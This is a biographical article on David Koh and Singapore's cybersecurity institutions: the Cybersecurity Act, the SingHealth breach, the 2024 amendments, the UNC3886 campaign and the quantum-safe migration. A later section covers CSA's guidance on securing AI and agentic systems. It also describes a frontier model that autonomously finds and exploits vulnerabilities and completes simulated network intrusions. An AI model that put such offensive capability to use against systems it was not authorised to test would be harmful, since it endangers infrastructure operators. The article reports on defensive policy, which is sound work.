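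- The draft required audits and risk assessments only every three years. Some respondents thought this too seldom, and the Act made both more frequent. The government refused to help with the cost.

Licensing drew the strongest opposition. The draft would have required licences for individual penetration testers as well as for companies, and critics said this would hold back a young industry and make it hard to fly in specialists during an emergency. The government dropped licences for individuals but kept them for companies that offer penetration testing or monitor clients' systems, because these services were already in wide use. According to CSA's *Cybersecurity Act*, such companies also see their clients' sensitive information.

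The government assured respondents that it did "not currently intend" to designate systems located wholly overseas, and that suppliers' systems would not count as CII. The 2024 amendments changed both positions.

### The SingHealth breach

Singapore's largest breach of personal data took place after Parliament had passed the Act but before it came into force. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, intruders copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, the country's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. They also took the medication records of about 160,000 of these patients, including Prime Minister Lee. The intruders had first entered the network in August 2017.

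Database administrators at Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), which ran the computers, noticed the unusual queries on 4 July and stopped them. IHiS did not report the attack to CSA until 10 July. CSA investigated with IHiS and concluded that the attack was deliberate, targeted and well planned. The government told the public on 20 July, when Koh appeared with the health and communications ministers at a press conference.

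Koh already had the title of Commissioner, but he could not use the powers that went with it. The duty to report in section 14 and the investigation powers in sections 19 and 20 did not take effect until 31 August. In July the main cybersecurity power was still section 15A of the older Act. It is not publicly known whether the minister used it. CSA may not have needed it, because SingHealth and IHiS were both publicly owned and cooperated.

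The minister then set up a committee of inquiry under another law, the Inquiries Act, and the Personal Data Protection Commission fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000 under the data protection law.

The new Act would have helped with slow reporting. Acute hospital care is among its essential services, so the owner of a designated hospital system would have had to report an attack within hours, whereas IHiS took six days. But the committee's January 2019 report also found that IHiS staff had seen signs of the intrusion and failed to respond or pass on warnings in time. The Act's deadline starts when an owner becomes aware of an incident, so it does little good if employees do not recognise one or are reluctant to report it.

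### The 2024 amendments

By 2024 many companies had moved important systems to cloud providers, and the original Act dealt poorly with computers that an essential service used but did not own. Parliament passed the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act on 7 May 2024. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, brought much of it into force on 31 October 2025 through the Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement) Notification 2025* (2025). The main changes were these:

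- **Virtual and overseas systems.** The Commissioner can designate a virtual computer as CII. Under section 7(1A), the Commissioner can also designate a system located wholly abroad if its owner is in Singapore.
- **Systems that belong to suppliers.** Under the new Part 3A, a company that relies on somebody else's computers for an essential service must get a legally binding promise from their owner to meet security standards, arrange audits and report incidents. If it fails to get one, the Commissioner can order it to stop using the system.
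- **Temporary systems.** The Commissioner can regulate a system for up to a year at a time if it is at high risk for a limited period. CSA's *Provisions in the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act to Come Into Force* (2025) gives elections and the distribution of vaccines as examples.
- **More reporting.** Owners must report suspected advanced persistent threats within two hours. They must also report certain incidents in their other systems and in suppliers' systems that connect to their CII.

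Under the rules on suppliers, the provider of the essential service is still responsible and deals with the supplier by contract, as in the 2017 position. The Commissioner can now also cut the supplier off. This is a severe threat, but it would be hard to carry out against a cloud provider that a hospital or bank could not quickly replace.

Other amendments had not taken effect by November 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). They cover organisations that hold sensitive information or perform a function of national interest, major providers of cloud services and data centres, and a new system of penalties. The text on Singapore Statutes Online refers to these rules but omits the parts that would establish them.

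The amendments also changed the legal standing of CSA. It had been an administrative body since 2015, and from 2018 its chief executive also held a statutory post. Since 31 October 2025, section 5(2) has named the Commissioner's office the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. A new section 6A makes it an offence to use CSA's symbols without permission. The individual officer is still the Commissioner, and the Act does not make CSA a separate corporation. Koh served as Commissioner under this arrangement for his last eight months in the post.

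### The UNC3886 campaign

UNC3886 is the name that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, uses for a hacking group it links to China. The group specialises in espionage and often breaks into network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor. Shanmugam announced at CSA's anniversary dinner on 18 July 2025 that the group was attacking Singapore's critical infrastructure, but he did not name a country or the targets.

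On 9 February 2026 CSA and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the telecoms regulator, disclosed that the group had targeted all four of Singapore's major telecoms companies: M1, SIMBA, Singtel and StarHub. In one case it used a previously unknown flaw to get past a firewall, and took a small amount of technical data. It also used software designed to hide its presence. Investigators found no sign that it had disrupted services or stolen customers' records.

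The government's response, Operation Cyber Guardian, had by then lasted more than 11 months and involved over 100 specialists from six agencies, including the SAF's digital and intelligence service. CSA and the regulator worked with the companies to close the intruders' routes into the networks and watch for their return. It was Singapore's largest joint cyber operation up to then, and an example of the military help for civilian infrastructure that MINDEF had planned for in 2017.

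Koh was chief executive and Commissioner throughout this period, so he was responsible for CSA's share of the work. His personal role is harder to identify because ministers made the main announcements and the government gave few operational details. It is also not known whether he issued formal orders under the Act. The Act already covered telecoms networks, so he could demand information and direct repairs, powers he had lacked during the SingHealth breach. The two-hour rule for suspected advanced persistent threats came into force during the operation.

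## AI and quantum posts, retirement and present roles

While he ran CSA, Koh was also MDDI's Chief (Digital Security and Technology) from January 2022 and its Chief Quantum Advisor from August 2025. He gave up both posts in May 2026, shortly before he retired.

In the first post, he oversaw the ministry's digital security policy and technology development, according to the Milken Institute's *David Koh* (2025), a conference biography. In the second, he oversaw national policy and strategy on quantum technology. Both posts overlapped with his work at CSA. MDDI credits him, as CSA's chief executive, with Singapore's approach to AI security and to "quantum-safe migration", the replacement of encryption that quantum computers could break. Lee (2026), in *Singapore cybersecurity chief David Koh retires*, a Straits Times report, attributes the same work to Koh's two ministry posts. CSA published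 the resulting guidance, so it is hard to separate Koh's work for the ministry from his work for the agency.

He also sat on two expert panels, one for the Monetary Authority of Singapore and one on cybersecurity in healthcare.

### The move to quantum-safe encryption

Banks, websites and government systems use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to prove who they are. Its most common forms, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that would take ordinary computers impractically long to solve, but that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve quickly. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once one exists. Information that must stay secret for decades is therefore already at some risk.

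In October 2025 Koh told Techsauce that he believed in a "first-mover disadvantage" in adopting new encryption, because a company that moved too early might choose the wrong kind and have to start again. He recommended two steps that would be useful whichever methods prevailed. Organisations should first find out what encryption they used and where, which he admitted was often unknown. Then, as they replaced their equipment every three to five years, they should buy systems with enough memory and processing power to run newer algorithms, an approach engineers call crypto-agility.

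That same month CSA published a draft handbook on the migration and a draft self-assessment questionnaire, the Quantum Readiness Index, for public comment (CSA's *CSA Releases A Quantum-Safe Handbook And Quantum Readiness Index* (2025)). Koh had been Chief Quantum Advisor for less than three months, so the drafting had probably begun before his appointment. CSA and two other agencies issued the final versions on 16 July 2026, two weeks after he retired.

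The final handbook has three dates for owners of CII. Marin Ivezic, a consultant, sets them out in PostQuantum's *Singapore Tells Its Critical Infrastructure to Finish Quantum-Safe Migration by 2031* (2026):

- **31 March 2027:** owners submit a migration plan to CSA.
- **1 January 2028:** new CII systems should support quantum-safe algorithms or be ready for them.
- **31 December 2031:** owners should have finished the migration and stopped using vulnerable cryptography.

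This pace is faster than Koh's remark about first movers might suggest, but the two are compatible. Equipment only has to be ready for the new algorithms to meet the 2028 target, and that is close to what Koh meant by crypto-agility. Choosing an algorithm had also become less risky, because the US standards institute NIST had standardised the main ones that the handbook recommends.

It is unclear whether the dates are binding. CSA calls them requirements in *Quantum-Safe Migration Handbook and Quantum Readiness Index* (2026), its summary of the two documents, but the handbook carries a disclaimer that it is not mandatory. Under the Cybersecurity Act, the Commissioner imposes duties on CII owners through codes of practice or written directions. By early August 2026, Ivezic had found no published code or direction setting these dates, though CSA could have issued one privately. He expected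 the dates to influence budgets either way, since CSA already supervises the companies concerned.

Ivezic thought the handbook was good overall. He especially liked its caution about quantum key distribution, a way of sending keys over special physical links. Singapore has invested in this technology, but the handbook treats it as a supplement for a few high-security connections and puts new algorithms first.

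Ivezic's main complaints were about evidence and cost. CSA cited no source for its statement that, by expert consensus, a code-breaking quantum computer would arrive within five to ten years. A 2025 survey of 26 experts put the chance of one within ten years at only 28 to 49%. CSA also wanted migration plans by the following March without estimating what the migration would cost. Ivezic doubted that every operator could finish by 2031 and wanted a formal process for exceptions. Singapore's deadline is earlier than the 2035 date Britain and the EU have set for completing their migrations, but later than the 2029 date India has proposed for its critical infrastructure.

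### Guidance on AI security

Koh took a similar approach to AI, publishing advice early and revising it. He told Techsauce that governments and legislation did not move fast, so CSA put out initial guidance on new technologies, admitted that it didn't "have all the answers", and asked the public to comment.

CSA published its Guidelines on Securing AI Systems and a more practical Companion Guide on 15 October 2024, after a consultation that drew 28 submissions. Both documents cover ordinary security problems, such as compromised software from a supplier, and attacks particular to AI, such as manipulating a system into giving wrong or harmful results. CSA considered protecting the model alone insufficient, so its advice covers five stages of a system's life: planning and design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance, and end of life. For example, it advises organisations to assess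 the risks before building anything, test the system by attacking it before release, and dispose of the data and model securely at the end. The guidelines are voluntary, but CSA "strongly encouraged" organisations to adopt them, according to its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

An addendum deals with agentic AI, which can make plans and carry them out with little supervision. A successful attack on such a system can do more damage because it has access to tools and data. In *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), CSA recommends mapping each step of an agent's work to find where an attacker could interfere. Its examples include coding assistants and automated fraud detection. CSA consulted on a draft from October to December 2025 and released the final text on 17 June 2026, the day MDDI announced Koh's retirement. The addendum is also voluntary,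 as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes.

Voluntary guidance suits a technology that changes this quickly because CSA can revise it without going to Parliament, but careless organisations can ignore it. This is less of a problem for essential services, because an AI system that forms part of designated CII is still subject to the Act's rules on audits and reporting.

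### The open letter of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 Koh wrote an open letter to the boards and chief executives of CII owners. He said frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in the past month, according to Computer Weekly's *CSA: Take AI cyber threats to the boardroom* (2026).

The main trigger was Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Koh noted that it had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws not yet known to a program's makers. Anthropic had restricted the model to vetted defenders. Mythos was the first model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute to complete a 32-step simulated break-in to a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already widely available, and OpenAI had rated its cyber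 capability "High", one level below the top of the company's scale.

Koh argued that companies had designed their defences around assumptions that might no longer hold. Attackers could find flaws faster and more cheaply, write more convincing messages to trick staff, and exploit a flaw sooner after its disclosure. An operator that installs security updates once a month, for example, assumes that attackers will usually need longer than that to exploit a newly announced flaw. If they need only a day, the operator is exposed for most of the month even when its staff follow the schedule.

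He asked each board to commission a formal review of the company's cyber risks. The review was to establish whether the company's risk assessments covered AI-enabled attacks on both office computers and the systems that run physical equipment, and whether it could fix flaws and respond to incidents quickly enough. Companies also had to consider their dependence on suppliers and their own use of AI, particularly where AI tools had access to sensitive data or critical systems. The results were to go to the board or a senior risk committee. For each serious gap, the company should either plan a fix or explicitly accept the risk, and change its spending if necessary.

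Koh addressed the letter to boards because he did not think they should leave the problem to their IT departments. An IT manager can recommend faster repairs but usually cannot approve a larger budget or shut down a plant for them. Koh made an appeal and did not use his power as Commissioner to give binding directions. CSA planned to follow up with the sector regulators over the next few weeks.

Tan Kiat How, a minister at MDDI, sounded calmer in Parliament the same day. He called the threat a "continuum rather than a step change" and said nobody had yet seen AI agents run an entire attack campaign by themselves. However, he thought this was only a matter of time and expected open-source models to match Mythos within months. He and Koh differed more in emphasis than in what they wanted companies to do. Tan also said the government had no access to Mythos and was following its capabilities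 through partners that did, so Koh's warning about the model relied on other people's tests.

Other officials soon made similar appeals. Three days after Koh's letter, Australia's financial markets regulator told the firms it licensed to strengthen their defences urgently (Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC urges immediate cyber resilience measures amid rising AI-driven threats* (2026)). In June the cybersecurity heads of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, told business leaders that cyber resilience "is not an IT issue", in a statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). In Singapore, Shanmugam urged operators of critical services to act, and said the country had to defend itself better against AI and become expert at using it (Singapore Law Watch's *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences*).

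Koh returned to the subject in his first exclusive media interview since retiring, which the Singaporean broadcaster CNA published on 27 July. He looked back on his time at CSA, and the headline gives his view as *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way as before* (2026).

### Retirement and honours

Koh retired on 1 July 2026, and Gwenda Fong became chief executive and Commissioner the same day. She had been chief executive-designate since 1 April. Fong, then 48, had worked at the agency from 2017 to 2022 and helped draft and implement the Cybersecurity Act. After about a year at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, she was a deputy secretary at MDDI until March 2026. Her work there included laws against online harms. She had also worked at MINDEF and the Defence Science and Technology Agency, though MDDI mentions no military commands like Koh's.

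Koh received the Public Administration Medal (Gold) in 2017 and a Bar to it, meaning a second award, in 2025. He also has the military versions of the Silver and Bronze medals and the Commendation Medal (Military); Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr David Koh* lists these without years. In 2018 he won the first Billington CyberSecurity International Leadership Award.

### University appointment

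A month after retiring, Koh joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) as an Honorary Professor in its School of Computing, with effect from 1 August 2026. The school first announced him as Professor of Practice, in *Mr David Koh, Singapore's First Commissioner of Cybersecurity, Joins NUS* (2026). It later changed the title in that announcement to Honorary Professor but kept the date of 13 August. In both versions, his role is to advise the school on its strategy, curriculum and research priorities in AI and cybersecurity.
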